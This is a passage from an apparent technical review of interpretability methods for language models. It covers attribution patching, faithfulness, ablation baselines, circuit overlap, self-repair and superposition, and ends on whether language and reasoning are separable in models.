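This selection was reproducible. Running it separately on two halves of the sentences produced two sets of units that overlapped by 63 to 95 percent, depending on the phenomenon. Randomly labeling grammatical sentences as "grammatical" or "ungrammatical" reduced the overlap to 1.03 percent, about what chance would give.

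Jamaa and colleagues' localizers for theory of mind and mathematics failed, so the selected units still need an ablation test. Setting them to zero lowered accuracy on new sentences by an average of 7.61 points, compared with 1.68 points for the same number of random units. The effect ranged from 0.76 points in one of the seven models to 20.91 in another.

### Scoring a part by its effect

Activation patching tests directly whether a part matters. The researcher runs the model on "The keys on the cabinet", replaces one part's activation with the one it has on "The key on the cabinet", and records how far m falls. But each part needs a separate run, and the models that Han and colleagues studied each have 1.3 to 2.5 million MLP neurons.

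Attribution patching estimates all of these effects together. The score of a neuron with activation z is

score = (z on clean − z on corrupted) × ∂m/∂z

The second factor is the gradient, which is how much m changes per unit change in z. Running the model once on each sentence gives every activation. A single backward pass, the calculation developers use in training, then gives every gradient.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 3 on "keys" and 1 on "key", and a gradient of 0.2. Its score is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4, so patching it should lower m by about 0.4. A second neuron's activation changes just as much, but its gradient is 0. It scores 0 because its response to the noun's number doesn't affect the verb. A third neuron has a gradient of 5 but the same activation on both sentences. It also scores 0, because it could change the verb but carries no information about whether the noun was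 "keys" or "key". A localizer measures something like the change in activation alone, so it can't distinguish the first neuron from the second.

Researchers can score connections between components in the same way. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) multiplied the change in one component's output by the gradient of m with respect to a later component's input. This is called edge attribution patching (EAP) because each connection is an edge in the model's graph. It is more precise than scoring whole components, because an attention head might send information about whether the noun is singular or plural to many later components when only two of them use it to choose the verb.

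### Correcting the estimate

A gradient describes the effect of a very small change, but replacing "keys" with "key" may change some activations a lot. When Syed and colleagues compared their estimates with real patching in a small model, the match was fairly weak (R² = 0.27), and the estimates were typically about twice the real effects.

The worst errors occur where the gradient is zero. Suppose m, now measured on a scale without an upper limit, rises by 10 as z goes from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. z is 3 on the clean sentence and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching the neuron would lower m by 10, but the gradient at z = 3 is zero, so the neuron scores 0 and the search misses it.

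To avoid this, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024), in *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, averaged the gradient over several inputs between the corrupted sentence and the clean one, a technique known as integrated gradients. No word lies between "key" and "keys", so they blended the embeddings, which are the lists of numbers that represent the tokens when they enter the model. With five steps, the score is

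score = (z on clean − z on corrupted) × average of ∂m/∂z at 1/5, 2/5, 3/5, 4/5 and 5/5 of the way

If z rises from 0 to 3 in five equal steps in the example, its values are 0.6, 1.2, 1.8, 2.4 and 3. The gradient is 10 at the first value and zero at the rest, so it averages 2 and the score is 3 × 2 = 6. This is below the true effect of 10, but it is no longer zero, and more steps would bring it closer to 10.

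The combined method, EAP-IG, worked much better than plain EAP for agreement. In the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 32,491 edges, the circuits that plain EAP found didn't reproduce agreement at all until they contained 1,000 edges. One reason was that plain EAP underrated a connection that agreement depends on, from the embeddings to the first MLP block. EAP-IG gave it a high score.

EAP-IG is still an approximation. It ranked the most important edges better than plain EAP did, but it was not consistently better at estimating the size of their effects. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, traced most of the error in plain attribution patching to the way later layers respond to a change, and proposed adding a term for curvature. For a single neuron whose activation changes by δ,

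effect ≈ δ × ∂m/∂z + ½ × δ² × ∂²m/∂z²

The uncorrected score is less reliable when the second term is large relative to the first. If the first is 0.4 and the second is −0.3, the ratio of their sizes is 0.75 and the corrected estimate is 0.1. To save computation, Zhang and Wang suggest correcting only the parts with a high ratio. On Llama-3.1-8B, applying the correction in five smaller steps reduced the error by up to 82 percent.

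All of these scores are best used to shortlist parts. The evidence that the shortlisted parts matter comes from ablating them.

### Deciding how many parts to keep

Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1 percent of neurons for each task, which came to between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They used only neurons with positive scores, which push the model towards the right answer. In their 2025 study, Hanna and colleagues also included edges that push towards the wrong answer, reasoning that a complete account of how the model does the task has to include them. They took the smallest circuit that was at least 85 percent faithful, rather than one of a fixed size.

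To measure faithfulness, a researcher runs the model on the clean sentence but replaces the activations on every edge outside the circuit with those from the corrupted sentence. Then

F = (m of the circuit − m on corrupted) / (m on clean − m on corrupted)

Suppose the whole model has m = 0.8 after "The keys on the cabinet" and m = −0.8 after "The key on the cabinet". If the circuit gives 0.56, its faithfulness is (0.56 + 0.8)/(0.8 + 0.8), or 0.85. A circuit can score above 1 if it leaves out edges that make the right answer less likely.

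A faithful circuit may not be able to do the task alone. The rest of the model is still running and processing the fact that the sentence is about something on a cabinet, but with the wrong information about whether there was one key or several. Faithfulness therefore shows that the circuit is enough to carry the subject's number to the verb, given everything else the two sentences have in common.

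Equally faithful circuits can differ greatly in size. Averaged over the five models, the agreement circuit contained 0.71 percent of the edges, while the circuit for naming the colour of one object in a list contained 3.00 percent. Giving every circuit the same number of edges removes this difference but adds edges that the smaller circuits don't need. Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano (2026), in *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?*, tried matching circuits by faithfulness and by size. They suspect that the extra edges explain why some of their fixed-size circuits for spelling out a sum in words were also fairly good at calculating the answer.

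### What to put in a part's place

A neuron always has some value, so switching it off means replacing that value with another. The usual choices are zero, its average over many texts, and, in activation patching, its value on the other half of the minimal pair.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 5.2 when the subject is plural, 4.8 when it is singular, and close to 5 in all other text. Patching changes it from 5.2 to 4.8, which alters only the information about number. Replacing it with the average, 5.0, removes that information and leaves everything else intact. Setting it to zero also removes the information, but changes the activation by 5.2, which is 13 times the difference between singular and plural. In training, the later layers adapted to values of about 5 and never received a zero from this neuron, so they may produce nonsense when they do. The model might then fail at agreement,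 addition and everything else, even though the neuron only distinguished singular from plural. This risk is greatest with localizers, because they tend to select neurons with unusually large activations.

An average can also be a value that the neuron never takes. For example, a neuron that is at 0 in half of all texts and at 10 in the other half averages 5. A patched value is always one that the neuron does take, but patching puts other information in place of what it removes. Without information about whether the subject is singular or plural, a model will produce the right verb form about half the time, but with the wrong information it will produce the wrong form nearly every time.

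Han and colleagues compared the three methods on the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5. These are the average drops in accuracy, in points, after they ablated the top neurons for a language task:

| Replacement value | Other language tasks | Tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Patched | 19.6 | 0.4 |
| Average | 6.2 | 0.6 |
| Zero | 8.5 | 0.7 |

The damage varied about threefold with the choice of value, so performance drops from studies that used different values aren't comparable. All three values damaged language tasks far more than others. Zero wasn't always more destructive than the average, since it did slightly less damage within the formal reasoning domain (6.2 points against 8.0).

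Patching has another limitation when researchers test the parts on a different task. To see whether agreement neurons matter for subtraction, Han and colleagues run the model on a problem such as "132 − 129 =" and give those neurons the values they have on "130 − 129 =". If a neuron is essential to all subtraction but has the same activation on both problems, patching it changes nothing, so it looks irrelevant. Patching could therefore make two tasks seem more separate than they are. Replacing activations with averages or zeros avoids this problem, so it is reassuring that those methods also did little damage outside the language domain.

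### How much two sets overlap

Once there is a set of parts for each of two tasks, the simplest comparison is to count the parts they share. Intersection over union divides that count by the number of parts in either set:

IoU(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

Intersection over union (IoU) is 0 if the sets have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. It can't exceed the size of the smaller set divided by the size of the larger, because the intersection is never larger than the smaller set and the union is never smaller than the larger one. If the agreement circuit has 0.71 percent of the model's edges and the colour circuit has 3.00 percent, their IoU is at most 0.24, even if every agreement edge is also in the colour circuit. In that case it would be more informative to report recall, the fraction of one circuit's edges that the other contains, which would be 1 for the agreement circuit.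 But recall favours large circuits, since a circuit that contained the whole model would contain every edge of any other circuit.

IoU also needs a chance level. Take a model with 2 million neurons and draw two random sets of 0.1 percent, or 2,000 neurons each. Each neuron in the first set has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in the second, so the sets should share about 2. The union is then 3,998, and the expected IoU is 2/3,998, or about 0.05 percent. More generally, if each set is a fraction p of the model, the expected IoU is about p/(2 − p). For the probability of sharing exactly k parts by chance, Hanna and colleagues use the hypergeometric distribution,

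P(k) = C(|B|, k) × C(N − |B|, |A| − k) / C(N, |A|)

where N is the number of parts in the model and C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n.

Han and colleagues measured the overlap between tasks as intersection over union (IoU) and found 12.9 percent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 percent for tasks in different domains. These figures are roughly 260 and 60 times the chance level. When they kept the top 5 percent of neurons instead, the overlap between domains rose to 10.2 percent, but that is only about four times the new chance level of 2.6 percent.

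This chance baseline is easy to beat, however, because it assumes that every neuron is equally likely to be in a set, whereas the important neurons for most tasks are in the middle and later layers. If two sets both fell at random within the same tenth of the model, their expected IoU would be 0.5 percent instead of 0.05 percent, even if they had no function in common. The overlap between unrelated tasks is a more demanding baseline, and the 12.9 percent is about four times that overlap.

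An IoU is also easy to misread as the share of each set that the other contains. If two sets have n parts each and k in common, then J = k/(2n − k), and solving for k/n gives

share of each set in the other = 2J / (1 + J)

An IoU of 12.9 percent therefore means that each task shares about 23 percent of its top neurons with the other. An IoU of 33 percent means that they share half, and an IoU of 50 percent means that they share two thirds. Kryvosheieva and colleagues, who report the share directly, found that different tests of subject-verb agreement shared 40.29 percent of their units on average, which corresponds to an IoU of about 25 percent. This is high compared with Han and colleagues' figures, but about 60 percent of the units that the model uses for one test of agreement are still not in the set for another.

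### Running a task on another task's circuit

Overlap counts every part equally, but a few parts may do most of the work. Cross-task faithfulness takes this into account. To test the agreement circuit on pronouns, for example, a researcher runs the model on "The heroine went home because", keeps the clean activations on the edges of the agreement circuit, and replaces all others with those from "The hero went home because". If the model still prefers "she", the agreement circuit is enough for this task too. For task A and the circuit found for task B,

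F(A, B) = (m_A with B's circuit − m_A on corrupted) / (m_A on clean − m_A on corrupted)

Only the list of edges comes from task B. All of the activations come from task A's own sentences.

Overlap between two tasks' circuits usually rises with cross-task faithfulness, which measures how well one task's circuit works on the other task. Across the nine GPT-2 tasks that Hanna and colleagues compared in 2024, the correlation was 0.86 when they measured overlap in components. But moderate overlap predicted little. The circuit for naming a category (diamonds are gems) and the circuit for naming a capital's country had an intersection over union (IoU) of 0.58. The category circuit's faithfulness on the country task was 0.61, while the country circuit's faithfulness on the category task was only 0.2. IoU can't show this difference because it is the same in both directions. The category circuit was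 much larger, which probably helped it with other tasks.

Kisako and colleagues sometimes divide the cross-task faithfulness score F(A, B) by F(A, A), the score of task A's own circuit. A score of 0.3 then becomes 0.5 if A's own circuit scores 0.6, and 3 if it scores 0.1. They warn that small denominators can inflate the scores, and that readers need the original values to interpret them. They also caution against inferring from low overlap that two mechanisms are independent, since a few shared edges may be important to both tasks.

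### Every set against every task

None of these measures tells us what the model loses when a set is gone. For that, researchers need to ablate each task's parts and test the model on all the other tasks. The results form a matrix with a row for each set of parts and a column for each task. In this invented example, the entries are drops in accuracy, in points:

| Ablated parts | Agreement | Pronouns | Addition | Syllogisms |
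|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 40 | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| Pronouns | 20 | 35 | 2 | 11 |
| Addition | 1 | 2 | 45 | 13 |
| Syllogisms | 2 | 1 | 9 | 38 |
| Random | 1 | 1 | 1 | 11 |

The syllogism column shows that performance on syllogisms is fragile, since ablating random parts lowers the score by 11 points. The 12-point drop from ablating the agreement parts is therefore little evidence that the model needs its grammar to reason. Agreement and pronouns do seem to share something, because ablating the parts for either one hurts the other far more than ablating random parts does. The case for a single reasoning mechanism is weak. Ablating the syllogism parts lowers the addition score by 9 points, compared with 1 point for random parts, but the addition parts hardly matter for syllogisms.

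Han and colleagues built a matrix of this kind for 46 tasks, giving 2,070 combinations of one task's neurons with a different task. They left out the diagonal, where a task's neurons are ablated and the same task is tested, because damage there is expected. Ablating more neurons made the damage less selective. In the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, ablating the top 0.1 percent lowered scores by 18.3 points on tasks in the same domain and by 2.0 points on tasks in other domains. With the top 5 percent, the drops were 43.0 and 16.6 points, so the ratio between them fell from about 9 to less than 3.

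Summarising such a matrix in one number can be misleading. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* reports ablations of neurons for Chinese and for English in 17 models. Ablating the Chinese neurons hurt Chinese more than English in every model, but ablating the English neurons reliably hurt English more than Chinese in only five, so only those five showed a full double dissociation. Yet the sum of the two differences was reliably positive in all 17. If ablating the Chinese neurons lowers the Chinese score by 10 points and the English score by 2, and ablating the English neurons lowers both by 4, the differences are 8 and 0. Their sum is positive even though the English neurons aren't selective.

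The random row matters as much as the others. *Lesioned Multimodal Language Models Reproduce Aphasic Picture-Naming Patterns* (2026) compares damaged models with people who have lost some of their language after brain damage. Disturbing units that a localizer had selected made the models' naming errors resemble the patients'. But disturbing random sets of the same size produced errors that matched those of the patients as a group equally well. Without that control, the resemblance would have looked like evidence that the localizer had found the models' language units.

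A random set should match the selected one in number of neurons, in layer and in how much each neuron is changed. Neurons in some layers may be more sensitive than those in others, and a large change may do more harm than a small one. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a control, again using neurons for particular human languages. For each selected set in Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers drew the same number of random neurons from the same layers and shifted each by the same amount relative to its normal variation. Shifting the random neurons did about 1 percent as much damage as shifting the selected ones, and harmed the target language no more than other languages.

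## When does switching off a part mislead?

An ablation can be exact, repeatable and well controlled and still mislead about how a model is organised. The best-studied example comes from GPT-2 small, which completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". In 2022 Kevin Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to a circuit in which three attention heads, called name movers, copy the right name to the output. Removing those heads should therefore ruin the model's performance on such sentences.

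### Parts that make up for one another

Switching off a part can mislead when other parts compensate for it. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how much higher a model scores "Mary" than "John" before it turns scores into probabilities. Ablating the name-mover heads reduced this margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, because eight backup heads made up most of the difference by raising their own contribution from 0.57 to 1.68. Ablating both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects. Someone who ablated only the name movers would conclude that they account for about 11 percent of the margin.

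In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar compensation, now usually called self-repair, in a 7-billion-parameter model that completed factual statements. When they ablated one attention layer, a later one contributed more. Late MLP blocks, which normally lower the score of the most likely token, also lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these changes made up for about 70 percent of the drop in that score. Wang and colleagues had suspected that self-repair comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to do without them. But Google DeepMind had trained this model without dropout.

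Some self-repair requires no backup, because a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size before computing its final scores. Suppose the right token has a score of 10, and one head supplies 0.5 of it. Without that head, the stream is slightly smaller, so the model might scale up the rest by 2 percent. The score becomes 9.5 × 1.02 = 9.69, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, estimated that this rescaling might explain 30 percent of the self-repair they saw. They found self-repair in many models on ordinary text, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next.

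Self-repair can also make tasks that share a part look separate. Suppose tasks A and B both rely on part y, but only A has a backup for it. Switching off y might lower the score on B by 40 points and on A by 4, so y would look like part of a mechanism for B alone.

Gong and colleagues looked for backups by ablating each remaining head twice, once in the intact model and once with the name movers already removed, and ranking the heads by how much the effect grew. This method ranked a known backup above a randomly chosen other head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that uses only the intact model. They also removed the name movers while freezing the eight backups at their original activity, so that the backups couldn't compensate, and the margin fell by a further 0.57.

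Removing a circuit does not always reveal a backup. In *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers removed a circuit that distinguishes living from non-living things and searched again. They found no strong, compact replacement, though they could have missed one spread over many connections. The amount of self-repair also depends on training. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that further training on the name task increased the self-repair of one of the name movers.

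### Counterweights that were already active

The word "backup" suggests a part that does nothing until another part fails. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that in many cases nothing switches on. They studied how four models judge whether a statement is true. In each model, one or two core neurons carried slightly more than half of the verdict. The researchers varied the signal in these neurons gradually and measured how much each later neuron or direction helped the verdict. The results roughly fitted a straight line,

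E = own + γλ

where E is the later part's contribution, "own" is what it contributes without the core's signal, and γ is a fixed slope. The dose λ is 1 when the core neuron has its ordinary activity and −1 when it has the activity it would have on the opposite statement. At 0 it is halfway between the two.

Suppose the core supplies 3 points and a later neuron has own = 0 and γ = −1. In the intact model, the later neuron subtracts 1 point, leaving 2. At λ = 0, both contribute nothing, so the verdict loses 2 points although the core supplied 3. The later neuron is a counterweight that followed the same rule before and after the ablation, though it looks as if the model repaired the missing point. The drop of 2 correctly measures the core's net contribution. If the later neuron had been a dormant backup, the drop would have understated what the core was doing.

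Of the 81 later neurons and directions that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the contributions at doses in between (R² from 0.65 to 0.91). However, the researchers tested only one task and selected parts whose output relates to words such as "true" and "lie", so the proportions may not hold elsewhere.

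Zero ablation can also be a drastic change on the dose scale. If a neuron's activation is 5.2 for plural subjects and 4.8 for singular ones, setting it to zero on a plural sentence is a dose of −25, far outside the range of −1 to 1 where Ahmad and colleagues found the linear relationship. Varying the dose in small steps within that range helps to distinguish a counterweight, which responds in proportion, from a backup that starts working only once the signal has fallen far enough.

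Parts of a model often oppose each other even when nothing is ablated. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. The cosine similarity between the two contributions averaged about −0.2, so if the two are equally large, the second cancels about a fifth of the first. Models show this tendency only after training. GPT-2 doesn't show it even then, so the tendency can't explain the name movers' backups.

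### Effects that depend on the rest of the model

The strongest name mover can look important or unimportant depending on how a researcher tests it. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, patched it in both directions. When they ran the model on the original sentence but gave the head its activity from a corrupted one, the margin fell by only 0.294, because other heads still supplied the name. When they ran the model on the corrupted sentence and restored the head's original activity, the margin rose by 2.575, which shows how much the head can contribute when the others don't supply the name.

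Comparing the two directions is an easy way to check whether a part's effect depends on the others. For subject-verb agreement, where the sentences in a pair differ by one word, the two rankings of heads were almost identical, with a correlation of 0.996. For the name task in GPT-2 medium, where the corrupted sentence repeated no name, the correlation was only 0.15. Closer pairs would reduce the disagreement, but they can hide relevant heads. If the corrupted sentence only swaps Mary and John, both sentences still repeat a name, so four heads that help to detect the repetition drop out of the top 26.

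Ablating all 26 heads in the circuit lowered the margin by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads in the model lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads help when the circuit is intact, and ablating them lowers the margin by 1.44. Once the circuit is gone, they push the model towards the wrong name, so ablating them as well raises the margin by 1.08. Part of the damage from ablating the circuit therefore comes from undamaged heads that no longer work properly, which is what Farah warned about in brains.

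The backups are a mixed group. One hurts performance in the intact model but helps once the name movers are switched off, as a strong enough counterweight would. Three of the four that most resemble name movers have about the same effect whether the name movers are on or off.

These interactions aren't always large. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) reports a direct test on the connection from another group of heads to a name mover in the same circuit. With the name mover's output held fixed, the interaction changed the effect by a median of 2.62 percent.

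### Several functions in one neuron

Switching off a neuron is informative about a function only if the neuron has one function. Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network can represent more features than it has neurons by giving each feature a direction in the space of neuron activations, as long as few features are present at once.

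Suppose two neurons have to represent three topics. The network can place their directions 120 degrees apart:

| Topic | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Music | 1 | 0 |
| Chess | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Law | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To test for a topic, the next layer multiplies each neuron's activity by that topic's entry in the table and adds the products. On a text about chess, the total is 1 for chess and −0.5 for each of the other two topics, so the totals clearly show which topic is present.

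Setting neuron 1 to zero wipes out music but leaves chess and law distinguishable. Setting neuron 2 to zero leaves music intact but makes chess and law look identical. This grouping comes from how the three directions happen to line up with the neurons, so it doesn't show that music has its own neuron while chess and law share a mechanism. If all three directions were turned by 30 degrees, the network would work just as well, but law would seem to be the topic with its own neuron.

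Comparing lists of neurons fails to separate abilities that use the same neurons but different directions. It can also make one mechanism look like two. Suppose two tasks use a single direction spread evenly over 1,000 neurons, and a researcher keeps the top 100 for each task. Because the neurons matter equally, which ones make each list depends on noise. The lists will share about 10 neurons, for an intersection over union of 10/190, or about 5 percent. Ablating the neurons on either list would reveal the mistake, because it would impair performance on both tasks about equally.

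Researchers can check more directly by removing the direction itself, along with random directions for comparison. Superposition makes even this slightly imprecise. In the example, removing the chess direction also weakens music by a quarter, because the two directions aren't perpendicular. The problem is much smaller in a large model. Two random directions in a stream of 4,096 numbers are so close to perpendicular that removing one typically weakens the other by far less than 1 percent. Related features may lie closer together than random ones, so researchers still need to test the other ability. Knowing which directions to try is also hard. McGrath and colleagues ablated whole layers because nobody had settled how to group neurons into meaningful units, and they acknowledged that layers were probably too coarse.

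### Several circuits for one behaviour

A network can contain many circuits that each perform the same task, though researchers often write about "the circuit" as if there were only one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on networks small enough to search exhaustively. Their main example had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. They ran every possible circuit as a separate network, and 85 got every answer right.

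They then tried to interpret each circuit by finding logic gates, such as AND and OR, that matched the activity of each neuron. The average circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations, for a total of 45,543. They also started from two algorithms for XOR and looked for sets of neurons that behaved like an algorithm's intermediate steps, even when they changed the neurons' values. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

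Many of the 85 circuits may differ only by a redundant connection, but the interpretations include different algorithms, and preferring the smallest circuit still left more than one candidate. When Méloux and colleagues widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic functions at once reduced the number, at least up to four functions. Language models are far larger than these networks but also learn far more tasks, so it is hard to say which effect would be stronger in them.

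Claims about faculties that rest on circuit overlap are weaker if a task has many adequate circuits. If two tasks each have 85, there are 7,225 pairs to compare, and a published IoU describes one of them. Researchers should therefore repeat the search on the same task with different examples and see how much the results differ. Low overlap between tasks is weak evidence of separate mechanisms unless overlap within a task is clearly higher. *Certified Circuits* (2026) reports that swapping in equivalent examples can change a circuit substantially, and repeated searches helped Bayat Makou and colleagues recognise phantom specialization in their copying circuits.

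A better-chosen intervention can sometimes rule out the wrong circuits. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives an example in which parts A and B both copy an input X, which is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either part is 1. Setting either part alone to 0 leaves every answer correct, so A alone and B alone each pass as a complete circuit, and neither is simpler than the other. But if a researcher sets A to 1 while X is 0, the output becomes 1, whereas the circuit containing only B predicts 0. Doing the same to B rules out the circuit containing only A, which leaves the circuit with both parts as the only one that predicts every result.

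### Networks that have learned nothing

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found places in its brain that seemed to respond, because they had tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. The equivalent check in AI is to run a method on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing, and see whether the method still produces a positive result.

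Switching off a part can mislead when the method used to select it would also select parts of an untrained network. *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) repeated a test that selects neurons by whether they respond to the number of objects in a picture, much as a localizer would. In one layer of a network trained to recognise objects, 9.6 percent of the neurons passed, compared with 12.8 percent in an untrained copy. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) examined sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for finding meaningful directions in a model's activations. On standard measures of quality, the directions often scored about as well in random transformers as in trained ones.

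*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns this comparison into a statistical test. The researcher applies the same method to the trained network and to N randomised copies, and computes

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

With 20 copies, the smallest possible p is 1/21, or just under 0.05. The paper applies the test to probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations. Probes for whether a film review is positive did better than chance at every layer of BERT, an early Google language model, but at no layer were their results statistically distinguishable from those on 100 randomised copies. This is probably because words such as "excellent" reveal the answer before the model has computed anything.

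Ablation is less prone to this problem because an untrained model already performs at chance and has no ability to lose. The problem can still arise when researchers choose which units to ablate. Kryvosheieva and colleagues shuffled labels to show that their grammar units weren't a product of noise. Shuffling can't show that training produced those units, since a random network might also respond consistently to different words. Running the localizer on an untrained copy of the model would test whether training produced them.

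### Transistors and video games

Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied neuroscience's methods to a chip that engineers understood completely. They simulated it running three video games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, and removed its transistors one at a time. Removing some of them stopped one game and left the other two running. These transistors carry out simple operations that any program can use, so it would be wrong to conclude, by the usual reasoning, that they are Donkey Kong transistors or Space Invaders transistors. Presumably only one of the three games could not run without the operations that were lost.

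Random controls wouldn't have exposed this mistake, because the damage really was selective. Searching for selective damage makes the mistake more likely. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026) describes a search for sets of attention heads whose removal makes a model's language resemble a chosen type of aphasia, which is language loss after brain damage. In 37 of the 54 sets, leaving any one head out of the set undid the effect. This doesn't show that each head is specific to that type of aphasia, because the search had already discarded heads that weren't needed for the effect. The damage also extended beyond the chosen symptom, with the median number of correct answers on a separate 15-item test falling from 8.5 to 4.

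One reply to Jonas and Kording is that video games were a poor choice of task. Two games differ in many ways, so a transistor that only one of them needs could be doing almost anything. Suppose a researcher instead ran two short programs that differed only in that one added 3 and 4 and the other added 3 and 5. Patching transistor states from one run into the other would identify the transistors that carry the difference through to the sum. Testing those transistors in many other programs would then show that they matter wherever the chip adds in the same way. Feucht and colleagues did something similar with Llama's addition neurons.

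The reply is sound, but it helps most when the researcher already suspects that the chip adds. In the example with parts A and B, it was obvious which intervention would separate the circuits, but *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls finding such interventions in large networks an open problem. Finding them is even harder for faculties, because a reasoning test, like a video game, involves many operations at once. If ablating some neurons impairs performance only on the reasoning test, the next step is to try tasks that test other faculties but use one of the same operations. For example, if the reasoning test involves comparing two numbers, the researcher could ask the model to recall two dates and say which is earlier.

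## Are language and thought separate in language models?

In 2005 Rosemary Varley and colleagues found that patients with severe agrammatic aphasia, whose brain damage had left them with very little grammar, could still do arithmetic, even with one operation nested inside another. Kisako and colleagues, who review this research, take it as evidence that adults can calculate without an intact language system. If language models are organised the same way, researchers should be able to ablate a model's grammar without harming its arithmetic.

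### The language network and two kinds of competence

The "language network" is neuroscientists' name for the brain areas that respond more to sentences than to lists of non-words, mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes. Hanna and colleagues summarise evidence that this network responds equally to grammar and word meaning, and to speech and print, and that it works similarly across languages. It doesn't overlap with the regions for perception, movement or reasoning about other people's minds.

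Some neuroscientists dispute this view. Elliot Murphy and Oscar Woolnough argue that it relies too heavily on brain scans that show which stimuli an area responds to most. Stephanie Forkel and Peter Hagoort question separating the form of language from its use. Tomoya Nakai and Kazuo Okanoya found in 2018 that sentences and arithmetic expressions prime each other, meaning that handling a structure in one affects how people handle a similar structure in the other.

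*Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Ivanova and colleagues, 2024) applied the distinction between language and thought to AI by separating formal competence from functional competence. Formal competence is getting the form of language right, including grammar, word formation and word meanings. "The keys is in the drawer" is a formal error. Functional competence is using language to do things in the world, which also takes reasoning, factual knowledge, keeping track of a situation and understanding other people. "The keys are in the drawer, so the drawer is in the keys" is a functional error, because the grammar is correct but the reasoning is not.

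At the time, models wrote fluently but often reasoned badly. Mahowald and colleagues suggested that models might reason better if the two competences were as separate in them as in the brain, whether by design or through training. Models now reason much better. Ordinary transformers still have no built-in division of this kind, so any separation in them must have come from training. Mahowald and colleagues define formal competence as the computations that the human language network performs, so a model could be clearly divided along a different boundary.

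### Units that respond to sentences

AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, looked for a counterpart of the brain's language network in 18 models. They used the neuroscientists' stimuli, 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 strings of 12 non-words. In each model they selected the 1 percent of units that responded most reliably to the sentences. In a Llama model with 32 layers and 4,096 units per layer, that is 1,311 units out of 131,072.

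These units behaved somewhat like the brain's language areas. They responded most to new sentences and less to scrambled words, to sentences with invented nouns and verbs, and to scrambled non-words. They also responded more to ordinary language than to equations and computer code.

AlKhamissi and colleagues then set these units to zero in ten models. Five of the models had completed "The quick brown fox" with "jumps over the lazy dog", but all five produced nonsense after the ablation. Mistral, for example, mostly repeated the word "fool". When the researchers instead zeroed the same number of randomly chosen units, four of the five still gave the right ending, and the fifth only replaced "dog" with "lamb". Ablating the selected units caused a large drop on three language benchmarks even when they made up only 0.125 percent of a model's units, or about 164 in the Llama model.

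The models therefore need these units for language, but the experiment can't show whether they also need them for thought. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that an ablated model can't understand its input, so it fails any task given in words. Researchers can give a patient with aphasia a problem without words, but a text-only model receives everything as text. In an interview with EPFL, the Swiss university where he did the research, AlKhamissi proposed an experiment on a model that also takes images. Researchers could ablate its language units and test whether it can still recognise objects and do mathematics.

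A narrower ablation can leave a model able to read. Han and colleagues found that ablating the neurons for one language task lowered accuracy by 20.4 percent on other language tasks but by less than 0.5 percent in other domains, even though those tasks were also in words. Their ablation was probably narrower because they selected neurons using minimal pairs. Comparing the two sentences in a minimal pair leaves out whatever both need, whereas comparing sentences with non-words can pick out anything a model needs to process a sentence.

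### Could a few very large units explain the damage?

Hanna and colleagues offer another explanation for the nonsense. Transformers contain a few outlier units whose activations can be 20 times as large as those of other units in the same layer. Merely storing these activations less precisely can make a model fail badly. If AlKhamissi and colleagues' localizer selected some of these units, setting them to zero would break the model even if they had nothing to do with language.

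The random control doesn't rule this out. Suppose ten of the Llama model's 131,072 units are outliers. A random 1 percent of the units would miss all ten about 90 percent of the time (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.90), so most random ablations would look harmless.

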